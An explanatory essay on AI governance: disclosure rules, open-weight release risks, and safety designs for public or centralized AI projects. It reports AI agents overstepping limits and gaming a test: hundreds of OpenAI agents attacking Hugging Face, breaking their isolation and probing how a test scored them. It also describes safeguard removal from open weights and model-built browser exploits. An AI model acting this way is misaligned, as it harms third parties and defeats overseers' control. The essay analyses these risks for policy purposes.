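That comparison works less well for other AI companies, because they don't have spies like the Soviet Union's. A company that learns a rival's new method works knows where to spend its money. Researchers with access to a model could also collect its answers and use them to train a cheaper copy. If only the careful companies published, they would be helping the careless ones. A law requiring every company to publish would solve part of that problem, at least within one country.

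Some evidence of danger is unsafe to publish. For example, a full account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to do the same. The government might have had a similar reason for publishing no evidence when it restricted Fable 5, but outsiders could not judge whether its reason was good. Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together, as Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts, because neither can see what the other has built.

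One compromise is to give outside experts security clearances and let them inspect everything. The United States does something similar with JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the government on secret projects since around 1960. If 100 cleared outsiders joined the 30 insiders in the example above, the chance of finding the easier mistake would rise from 45% to 93%, but the chance of finding the harder one would rise only from 3% to 12%.

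Cleared reviewers also depend on the government they are reviewing. They can warn officials and perhaps a congressional committee, but they may go to prison if they warn the public. The government can also revoke their clearances, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1954 to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war. The case against him was mostly about his past ties to communists, but it included his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

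The compromise would work better if somebody outside the project chose the reviewers, and if the reviewers had a legal right to publish their verdict even when their reasons had to stay secret. Voters would learn a lot from hearing, for example, that seven of the nine reviewers think a system is unsafe, and publishing this would reveal very little to a foreign spy.

### What companies have to reveal

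A company can withhold a training method or a worrying test result as a trade secret, without classifying it or making a national security argument. It can also give employees a financial reason to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, although he thought this would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after journalists reported it.

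California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, gives outsiders some rights. Its strictest rules cover developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to:

- publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
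- regularly send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish safety staff who report catastrophic ones.

The law covers unreleased models, which are the ones Kokotajlo worries about most. But the public doesn't see the summaries, and companies can black out trade secrets in what they publish. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

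SB 53's definition of a critical incident also has gaps. Loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, and deception counts if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might not qualify. States generally can't regulate the federal government without Congress's permission, so nationalizing OpenAI would probably exempt it from SB 53.

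The public learned about the attack in July 2026 mainly because the victim, Hugging Face, was free to talk. It disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it. In August two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident the same day OpenAI published its own. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They seemed more interested in understanding how the test scored them than in stealing the answers.

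This is much more than outsiders learned about the B-29 in five decades, and it took about six weeks. But METR could hardly have counted those messages without OpenAI's records, so the investigation depended on the company's cooperation. A company that expected a worse report could refuse to cooperate. A state laboratory could also invite METR in, but the investigators would first need security clearances, and officials could stop them from publishing.

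### Which arrangement reveals most

A public laboratory that classified nothing and published its research, as CERN does, would probably be the most open of all. It would have to answer freedom-of-information requests and wouldn't have shareholders who wanted its methods kept from competitors. A government might run a small public option that way, but it is much less likely to run its only frontier project so openly, especially if it took over the companies because it feared China.

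For the most capable models, outsiders would probably learn most if the companies stayed private and the law required them to publish their safety cases and admit evaluators who could report what they found. The present rules require much less, but the public still learns more under them than it could expect to learn from a classified project. A classified project would allow the least outside scrutiny, and a private company doing secret government work would allow only slightly more.

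Openness would shrink the leading developer's lead. If publishing let the nearest rival catch up by a month, a developer ten months ahead would still have nine months for testing, with thousands more people checking the results. The extra scrutiny seems well worth the lost month. A developer with a two-month lead would lose half of it, and might reasonably want to show its results to cleared reviewers first and publish them later.

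## Open release and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Publishing a safety case lets outsiders check a developer's reasoning, and publishing the model lets them check the model too. Supporters of a commons want frontier models, or at least the methods for making them, to be open to everybody. Many distrust governments about as much as they distrust companies, and would rather have no owner in charge.

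### The case for a commons

Anyone who has a model's weights can look inside it, alter it and repeat an experiment years later. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that several kinds of safety and security research need the weights. Closed developers regularly retire old models, so research on those models may become impossible to repeat. Open release also saves outsiders the cost of training. Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million to train at early 2024 prices, and others could download them for free.

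Researchers can't learn everything about a model from its weights. To find out why a model is prejudiced, for instance, they usually need its training data, which most developers of open models don't release.

Outsiders may help more with safety than with making models stronger. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) points out that engineers get constant feedback on their system's capability but can easily fool themselves about its safety. He also thinks outsiders may care more about the public good, since developers have their own reasons for wanting their system to perform well.

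Open release also protects users from the owner. A company with the only good model could raise its price, cut off a customer or decide for everyone what the model may say. If the weights are public, users can run their own copies and change how those copies behave. Neither the company nor a government can take them away, which appeals to anyone who relied on Fable 5 when the US government restricted it.

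But users who own a copy of a model still depend on the companies that make the chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares concentration in the markets for models and chips by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and one with four equal firms scores 2,500. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, but advanced chip packaging scores 8,100. The market for machines that print the most advanced chips scores 10,000 because one company makes them all.

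Leading companies can also profit from openness. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) argues that they can use it to gain data, sell infrastructure and control technical standards. A commons that depends on a company's strategy can stop growing when the strategy changes. Meta became known in AI for its open Llama models, but it did not release the weights of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026.

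The most ambitious claim for common ownership is that it could end the race between AI developers. If every developer gets every discovery, there is little reward for making one first.

### How publishing could slow a race

Gan tests this claim in his model of competing labs. In what he calls the ideal form of open source, every lab publishes each capability finding at once. All the labs then work from the same knowledge and reach the end of the takeoff period together. Their speed depends on z, the average share of computing power that they spend on capability research. This changes each lab's incentives in two ways:

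1. A lab can't get ahead. If it works harder, every lab arrives sooner, so its chance of winning the prize stays at 1/N, where N is the number of labs.
2. A lab gives away most of the time it saves. Suppose one of three labs does enough extra research to arrive three days earlier if it keeps the results private. If it publishes them, all three labs arrive one day earlier. The extra research adds the same danger either way, so the lab now takes that risk for a third of the benefit.

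Each lab's payoff is now

U = e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (Π/N + B).

As before, H is the accumulated hazard, T the length of the takeoff period, r the discount rate, Π the prize and B what a lab is worth without it. The last bracket no longer depends on anything the lab does. A little more research by one lab changes the logarithm of its payoff in proportion to

(1/N) × (rτ − H′),

where τ is the time that research saves and H′ is the hazard it adds. The 1/N multiplies both the benefit and the cost, so it doesn't affect the choice. The labs stop speeding up when H′/τ, the hazard per month saved, equals r. That is the same condition as under a common rule.

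In Gan's three-lab example, the average research share therefore falls to the common rule's 0.06% without anyone setting a speed limit. Because this is an average, one lab could spend 0.18% and the other two nothing. Openness is safer in this example because it makes companies less willing to pay for research their rivals can copy, an effect economists usually worry about.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal:

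- Companies publish late, which gives them a head start. By his formula, a four-month start would raise one lab's chance of the prize from 33% to 40% if the three labs were otherwise equal.
- They keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read what they publish, and the model leaves those rivals out.

He doesn't claim that labs would publish voluntarily. Each lab would gain by holding back a good idea, so someone would have to make labs publish. That would be difficult, because an inspector can count chips but can't easily tell when an engineer has had a new idea.

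The model also leaves out misuse, such as someone downloading a published AI system to attack a hospital. The only catastrophe it includes is a failure or loss of control at a lab.

### The private last step

Bostrom expects openness to make the end of a race more dangerous. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, and many of them will be close to the front. Suppose making a system controllable takes six months after the rest is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a month's lead may lose to a less careful rival if it does the same. The same problem arises if a safe system has to run much more slowly than an unsafe one. The earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a similar result, since the leader's safety level in a close race shrinks in proportion to its lead.

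Having more developers near the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each has a 5% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 14% with three developers and 79% with 30.

Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions largely because they disagree about whether a developer can make the final discovery in private. In Gan's ideal case, everyone gets that discovery at once, so nobody gains by making it first. Bostrom considers a winner who adds "a single final insight" to the ideas everyone shares. If the winner can use that insight before anyone copies it, being first still brings an advantage, and many developers are close enough to compete for it.

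A small group could also win. When developers keep their work secret, a large group has a big advantage because it can make all the discoveries it needs itself. When they share it, Bostrom suggests, a group's chance of making the last discovery might be roughly proportional to its size. Openness could then help a few people gain enormous power, the outcome its supporters most want to prevent. If progress depends mainly on chips, openness would instead favour whoever owns the most.

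Bostrom's assumption seems closer to how the companies work now. They use new models internally before the public hears about them, and the last step might be a training run so large that only one company has enough chips for it. Partial openness could therefore make racing worse than any other arrangement would, because it narrows the leads without removing the prize for winning. Gan's main results can't test this, because his labs start level and so have no leads to narrow.

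Openness probably does less harm early on, because most early findings will have spread by the final stage anyway. Bostrom therefore considers a project that starts open and closes later. He adds that such a project can't credibly promise to share the final result, since everyone knows it could close later.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or fix a fault for everyone at once. After it releases the weights, it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online.

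The safeguards on open models don't last either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the results of that training are in the weights. People who can change the weights can undo the training far more cheaply than they could build a model. Users also get around the safeguards on closed models, but the developers of those models can respond.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives much the same reasons why misuse of open models is harder to prevent and trace. It also notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Users could remove such safeguards from an equally capable model if its developer released the weights.

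### What an open model adds

People can already find dangerous information online and hack computers without AI. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, meaning how much danger an open model adds to what people can already do. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much risk there is without open models.
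3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of these steps. Those six hadn't shown that open models added risk, though the claim might still be true.

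Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two threats and reached different results. People had used Photoshop for years to make fake sexual images of others, but open image models let people without any skill make such images of a particular person, and many had already done so. Some of these models ran on a phone, so they could not be recalled. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

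They judged it to be low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model successfully, and both attackers and defenders already had automatic tools. They warned that this judgment assumed better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

By late 2026 that assumption looked doubtful. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a test of GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the updates reach users, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. A skilled hacker might have managed this without AI, so the marginal risk is mostly that attacks become quicker and cheaper.

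The test's result also depends on what we compare a model with. Suppose each of ten releases makes an attack 5% easier than the one before. Each looks harmless next to its predecessor, but together they make the attack 63% easier. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers, and they leave out AI takeover.

### How far behind open models are

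When an open model catches up with a closed one, anyone can get similar abilities without lasting safeguards, so defenders have until then to prepare. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, the best open models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones from January to late May 2026. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability.

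| Who measured it | Ability | Date | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The real gap may be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months. The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that the usual comparisons run models in a simple standard setup, without the software that developers train them to work with.

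In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Based on AISI's figures, open models of similar strength would follow between August and November. In mid-October the open model GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the best closed models had been in March or April. Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos only to selected organizations may therefore have given defenders about half a year.

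Open models may put up little resistance to misuse even before anyone alters them. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind the leading American models at hacking but ahead of the open model GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models are also much cheaper to run.

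Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. But the safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, because looking for a flaw to fix can seem the same as looking for one to exploit.

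Many of the best open models are Chinese, so nationalizing every American laboratory wouldn't stop people from downloading them. If an American project paused for longer than its lead over open models, those models might overtake it. Their progress would probably slow too, to the extent that their developers learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

### Testing the worst case

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a determined user could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they trained the larger model to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of danger, though it was slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI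 cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the models.

This is a much better test than asking an unaltered model dangerous questions, and other developers should copy it. But it can only cover the methods that exist when the researchers run it, and people can keep trying new ones on the weights for years.

The comparison with o3 also became less reassuring as other open models improved. On Epoch AI's index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 141 and o3 scores 147. By April 2026 an open model, Kimi K2.6, had reached 152, slightly above GPT-5's 150. OpenAI had given GPT-5 extra safeguards as a precaution because it might help novices make biological weapons. The index measures general ability, so these scores don't prove that Kimi K2.6 is as good at biology as GPT-5. But they suggest that a developer can't use OpenAI's 2025 results to justify releasing a model in 2026.

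Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of several fairly small models. They then tried to teach the models what was missing by training them on up to 300 million words and word fragments of relevant text. The models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with earlier kinds of safeguards, and the filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities.

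But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model that can write and fix software has already learned much of what an attacker needs. And it works only if the developer chooses to do it, and nobody can ensure that a developer in another country will.

### Between open and closed

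As a middle option, developers could delay an open release until defences are ready. A six-month delay helps against hacking, because software companies can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws first. It helps much less against a new disease, because vaccines and stockpiles can take years. A delay by one company also achieves little once another has released an equally strong model.

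A developer can also keep the weights on its own computers and let vetted people use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Kokotajlo's plan would do this on a larger scale, giving 10,000 researchers monitored access. Researchers could examine a model's inner workings without being able to copy it. That would bring many of the safety benefits of openness, and the developer could still cut off anyone who misused the model.

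Under vetted access, the company usually chooses whom to admit, and it may prefer paying customers to critics. A public body could choose instead. Askell and colleagues also suggest smaller steps, such as admitting visitors to laboratories, explaining release decisions and rewarding people who find faults. None of this would satisfy people who want a commons because they don't trust any owner.

Developers could also share safety findings while keeping their capability findings private. Bostrom considers this clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else. But the two kinds of findings can be hard to separate. For example, training a model on people's judgments of its answers began partly as safety research, and it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

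Sharing safety findings wouldn't stop a race, because the reward for winning would remain. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. But the labs speed up in response, so the chance falls only to 66%. That is still a large benefit for a measure that would burden the labs very little.

A more radical option is for a country's laboratories to share capability findings with one another but not with the world. In 1917 the US government pushed aircraft makers into pooling their patents. If American AI companies pooled everything they discovered, they would have much less reason to race one another, and criminals would get no new models. Gan notes that the arrangement would also have to keep foreign rivals out. More people would know each secret, so security would have to be better, and inspectors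 would have to check whether companies were withholding findings. Pooling would have many of the advantages and dangers of a centralized project without changing who owned the companies.

### Public laboratories can be closed

Public ownership doesn't make a laboratory open. The US government owns Los Alamos and keeps its bomb designs secret, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are private companies that publish the weights of many models. The principle that anything taxpayers pay for should be free for everyone to use is good for most research but bad for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

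A public laboratory doesn't have to earn money from its models, so it has less reason to hide useful safety research or to give weights away to hurt a competitor. But governments have their own motives. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that they increasingly treat openness as a strategic priority, and cites the White House's AI plan of 2025. A government that wants other countries to rely on its models may release them too readily, and one preparing for war may release nothing.

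Openness also affects how much a government would gain by taking over private laboratories. Bostrom argues that nationalization becomes more likely if companies are open about what their systems can do, because officials can see when to step in, but less likely if they publish their methods and code, because that leaves less for the state to take. A state that took over the leading companies now would get their chips, any staff who stayed, and a lead over open models of perhaps four to eight months.

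A government can restrict what a company releases without owning the company. But The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risks cover only certain closed models and leave out open ones. The reviews would do more good if they covered open models too, because nobody can withdraw an open model if reviewers later find a problem.

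## Safety rules in proposals for public AI

Whether a public laboratory is careful or reckless depends on who decides whether to release a model, what tests the model has to pass, who can stop the work and who checks it. Most proposals for public AI barely address these questions, because their main aim is wider access to AI or less dependence on a few companies.

"Public AI" is also a loose term. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of nine countries whose programmes ranged from paying private AI providers to running a public service.

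### Access and independence

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) make a fuller safety argument than most in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They want the US government to build its own data centres and models and hire its own experts. Private companies would continue to operate, but under rules like those for railways and electricity. They argue that companies spend too little on AI safety because safety is a public good, and that public employees and independent researchers need their own frontier models to study.

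They also think that if anyone builds a superintelligence, public employees should encounter it first, because a company might release it without enough testing, whereas the government could keep it in a closed, classified facility. They call the government "generally quite good at" guarding dangerous things such as disease samples. That assessment is too favorable, since the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground mistakenly shipped live anthrax for about a decade.

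But they don't turn this argument into rules. Their description of public AI includes no test that a model must pass, no one responsible for approving a release and no condition for stopping work. They expect political appointees, Congress and journalists to hold developers to account, though journalists would see very little of a classified facility. They also ask for independent oversight, mainly to protect people's rights.

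Some of the proposals' rules for private companies could hinder safety. One would require model developers to serve all customers on equal terms, which would stop a dominant company from shutting out its competitors. Without an exception for dangerous models, this rule might also stop Anthropic from offering Mythos only to selected organizations.

The proposals are also meant to prevent contractors from withholding a service because they disagree with the government. If the government had had its own model in 2026, Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use would have mattered less.

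Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that papers like the one he is critiquing are often six months out of date, which is "an eternity in the AI industry". A testing standard would go out of date just as fast if Congress wrote the details into law, so somebody would need the power to update it.

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published its proposal, *Public AI*, in September 2024. The online summary warns of a "major structural risk" that companies will neglect useful but unprofitable work, such as using AI to detect illegal mining. According to the Economic Security Project, the paper's ideas include voice data in more languages, tools for start-ups and fellowships. These may well be worth funding, and few of them could cause a catastrophe.

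*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposes a more ambitious goal, that the world should always have at least one fully open model, with public weights, data and code, that is nearly as capable as the best private ones. It also rates AI projects on six levels. Companies that share some of their software are at the bottom, and Spain's Alia, a model built with public data on public computers, is at the top. The ratings are based on openness, public purpose and public control, but not on how carefully a project tests its models.

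Under one proposal for public AI, anyone could download a model close to the frontier, and nobody could recall it. The proposal criticizes companies for racing with little regard for safety, but its executive summary doesn't require open models to pass a safety test before release.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) also calls for public institutions to support open AI. It notes that useful records of what people ask open models are scattered among many operators. The paper focuses on access and progress, but this scattering also makes misuse harder to spot.

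### Public projects under way

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, also provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller developers. The cluster is supposed to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and the law leaves the consortium to define those terms. The plan is due by January 1, 2027, if the legislature has funded the work. A cluster's owner can require tests from anyone who wants to train a large model on it, so the consortium could add strong safety rules to its plan fairly easily.

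The Genesis Mission is much bigger. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order in which he compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order requires the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, and to train models that speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology. In December 2025, two dozen organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to help.

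The order has rules on classification, cybersecurity and user vetting, which guard against theft and some misuse. It sets no test for dangerous abilities and gives nobody outside the executive branch the power to halt the work. These omissions are serious because the project covers biotechnology and robotic laboratories, and especially since the same department spent 2026 restricting its nuclear safety board.

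In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a research council for AI modelled on CERN. A pilot called RAISE followed in November 2025, with €107 million for using AI in science and for research on AI itself, including its safety. The EU also plans a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. None of these projects would create a public laboratory that could compete with OpenAI, and their main aim is European independence.

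A public laboratory in Europe would face rules that most of the American proposals lack. The EU's AI Act treats a public body that builds a general-purpose model as a provider, just like a company. If training takes more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm, and the developer has to test for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer or make it withdraw a model. The Act does not cover AI built only for military or national security purposes, such as a secret defence project.

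Apertus, the Swiss model, is already in use. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released it in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and took unusual care over copyright and privacy, for example by leaving out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. They tested the model for bias, toxic text and harmful answers. Every six months, they also ask users to download a filter that blocks personal data people have asked them to remove, but they can't make anyone install it.

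The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion word fragments. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per fragment, training took about 6 × 10^24 calculations. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, so Apertus took about a third as many, three years later. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI's Grok 4, which came out two months before Apertus, took about 80 times as many calculations as Apertus.

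Apertus's training compute is below the AI Act's threshold for the strictest duties and far below the 10^26 operations in SB 53. A model that weak is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so light testing seems reasonable. A public developer that built the near-frontier model Sieker and colleagues want would need much stricter rules.

### A design that starts from catastrophe

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the US government could run a single AGI project with less risk of disaster. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and argues that the project's leaders should keep measuring how hard advanced AI is to control and be willing to give up on building it quickly. She proposes seven safety features: reporting rules, pause protocols, a board, audit and risk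 monitoring, an intelligence division, a verification project and a plan for automated research.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list. They would have to report such an ability well before it became dangerous enough to require stopping work. Urgent warnings would go through something like CRITIC, a government alert system from 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

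Under one proposal, an engineer who disagreed with managers about a risk could use a dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three experts, ideally from outside the engineer's chain of command, would review the dispute and try to resolve it. The engineer could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case, and could appeal. The proposal would also change whistleblower law, which protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger". Such a danger is hard to prove for AI, so the law could instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely.

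Any member of staff, however junior, could stop a training run, much as Toyota's production-line workers can stop the line. One designated person would carry out the order, and would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt.

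A saboteur or a nervous engineer could abuse this power, but the delay looks small. If 500 people each stopped a run for no good reason once every ten years, and each stop lasted an hour, the project would lose about two days a year.

The project would also need approval to continue at several checkpoints: before and after a model's main training, before staff use the model inside the project, and before the model gets new permissions or more computing power. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, which a supermajority of the board would have to accept. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models in time, so she thinks pauses would probably be necessary.

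Her list of checkpoints doesn't include public release. Forethought's plan has the opposite gap, since its members vote on releases but perhaps not on the next training run. A project should hold votes on both.

Congress would create the board by law, and its members would be civilians who understand catastrophic risks from AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them much as presidents appoint members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but her board would have a veto, while the nuclear board can only advise. The proposed board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others. She admits the two are hard to separate, because fear of China could make board members accept more risk.

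When the nuclear board lost the members it needed to vote, the weapons plants kept running. In the same situation, the AGI project would have to stop at its next checkpoint, because it couldn't pass without a vote. A president who wanted the project to move quickly would therefore fill the seats, perhaps with people who always vote yes, so a lot would depend on whether the Senate rejected unqualified nominees.

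An internal audit team would check that staff followed the rules and look for dangers the rules had missed. A separate team's only job would be to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people who want to go ahead don't make the estimates themselves. This would expose disagreements like the one between NASA's managers and engineers. But nobody has a reliable method for estimating risks from AI, so the estimates could look more exact than they are.

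The intelligence division would track Chinese progress. It would be separate from the people building AGI, because they might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. It would also plan for an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, theft of the weights and a coup by people inside the project. In a long pause, for instance, the United States would tell China about the pause, ideally share the evidence of danger and try to negotiate a treaty.

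A team at one of the Energy Department's laboratories would develop ways to check that countries kept to such a treaty, including controls built into chips. The team could work outside the secret project and cooperate with other countries, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 on methods for monitoring nuclear tests.

Finally, the project would set board-approved limits on how much AI systems could speed up its research. If AI systems made the research 30 times faster, a project with 100 reviewers might need 3,000 to check it.

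The table compares this design with the others. The entries for Mozilla and for Sieker and colleagues follow those papers' own summaries.

| Proposal or project | Main aim | Who decides on release | Required tests | Who can halt work | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitaraman and Pascal | National security and independence from large companies | No specific rule | No set standard | No specific rule | Congress, courts, journalists and independent overseers |
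| Mozilla Foundation | Wider access to building AI | No specific rule | None | No specific rule | No specific body |
| Sieker and colleagues | Open alternatives to company models | No specific rule, but openness is the goal | None | No specific rule | Anyone, once a model is open |
| CalCompute | Access to computing power | Left to the consortium's plan | Left to the plan | Left to the plan | Left to the plan |
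| Genesis Mission | Faster science and national strength | The Energy Department | Security checks, but none for dangerous abilities | The department or the president | The department, which reports to the president |
| A public laboratory under EU law | European independence | The developer | Tests for large-scale risks above a size threshold | The developer; the Commission can order a withdrawal | The Commission |
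| Apertus | Openness, many languages and Swiss independence | The Swiss institutions | No special tests at its size; the developers chose their own | The institutions, until release | Anyone |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Avoiding catastrophe | No specific rule for public release; the board approves internal use | A safety case at each checkpoint | Any employee briefly; the board or the president for longer | Internal auditors and a separate risk team |

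### Which rules need an owner

Almost everything in this design could apply to private companies. Hastings-Woodhouse says the closest model for her board's binding power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which mostly regulates privately owned reactors. A law could require OpenAI to set up a dissent channel, let any engineer stop a training run, and keep its risk estimates separate from its managers. The government could pay for the intelligence division and the verification project without owning any AI company.

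Belfield describes how such regulation could grow in steps. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of a large training run. Later they would have to argue that it was safe, and eventually they might need approval before starting, as they do for rocket launches. Auditors would look for secret training runs, perhaps by sending puzzles to random chips, since a chip that is busy with something else will respond late. Regulators could also block a model's release. A company that refused to cooperate wouldn't get advanced chips. Only a few companies would need approval, perhaps once or twice a year each.

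Requiring approval in advance also weakens the argument that only an owner can easily hold back a model when no rule forbids its release. A company that needs a licence must make the case that its model is safe, and strange test results that nobody can explain are a good reason to refuse the licence.

Even a single project might not require the government to buy anything. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. People disagree about whether this would work without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

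Ownership does more than law when safety depends on changing what people want. Gan's model implies that a single owner of all the laboratories would have no reason to race them against each other. A law can forbid a training run, but it can't easily make a company put its best engineers on safety for two years or promote the person who raised an alarm. An owner can do both if it wants to. A public owner can also abandon a line of research and keep paying the staff, while a company with nothing to sell will run out of money.

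Sitaraman and Pascal argue that public researchers may also need a frontier model whose internals they can study freely. That would require a public laboratory or a legal right to study the companies' models, but not government ownership of OpenAI.

A safety board inside a state project faces the same political obstacle as a licensing system for private companies, because both need an act of Congress to be secure. The Trump administration rejected licensing for frontier models in June 2026. A government that won't let a regulator stop Anthropic seems unlikely to let a board stop its own project, particularly if it started the project to beat China.
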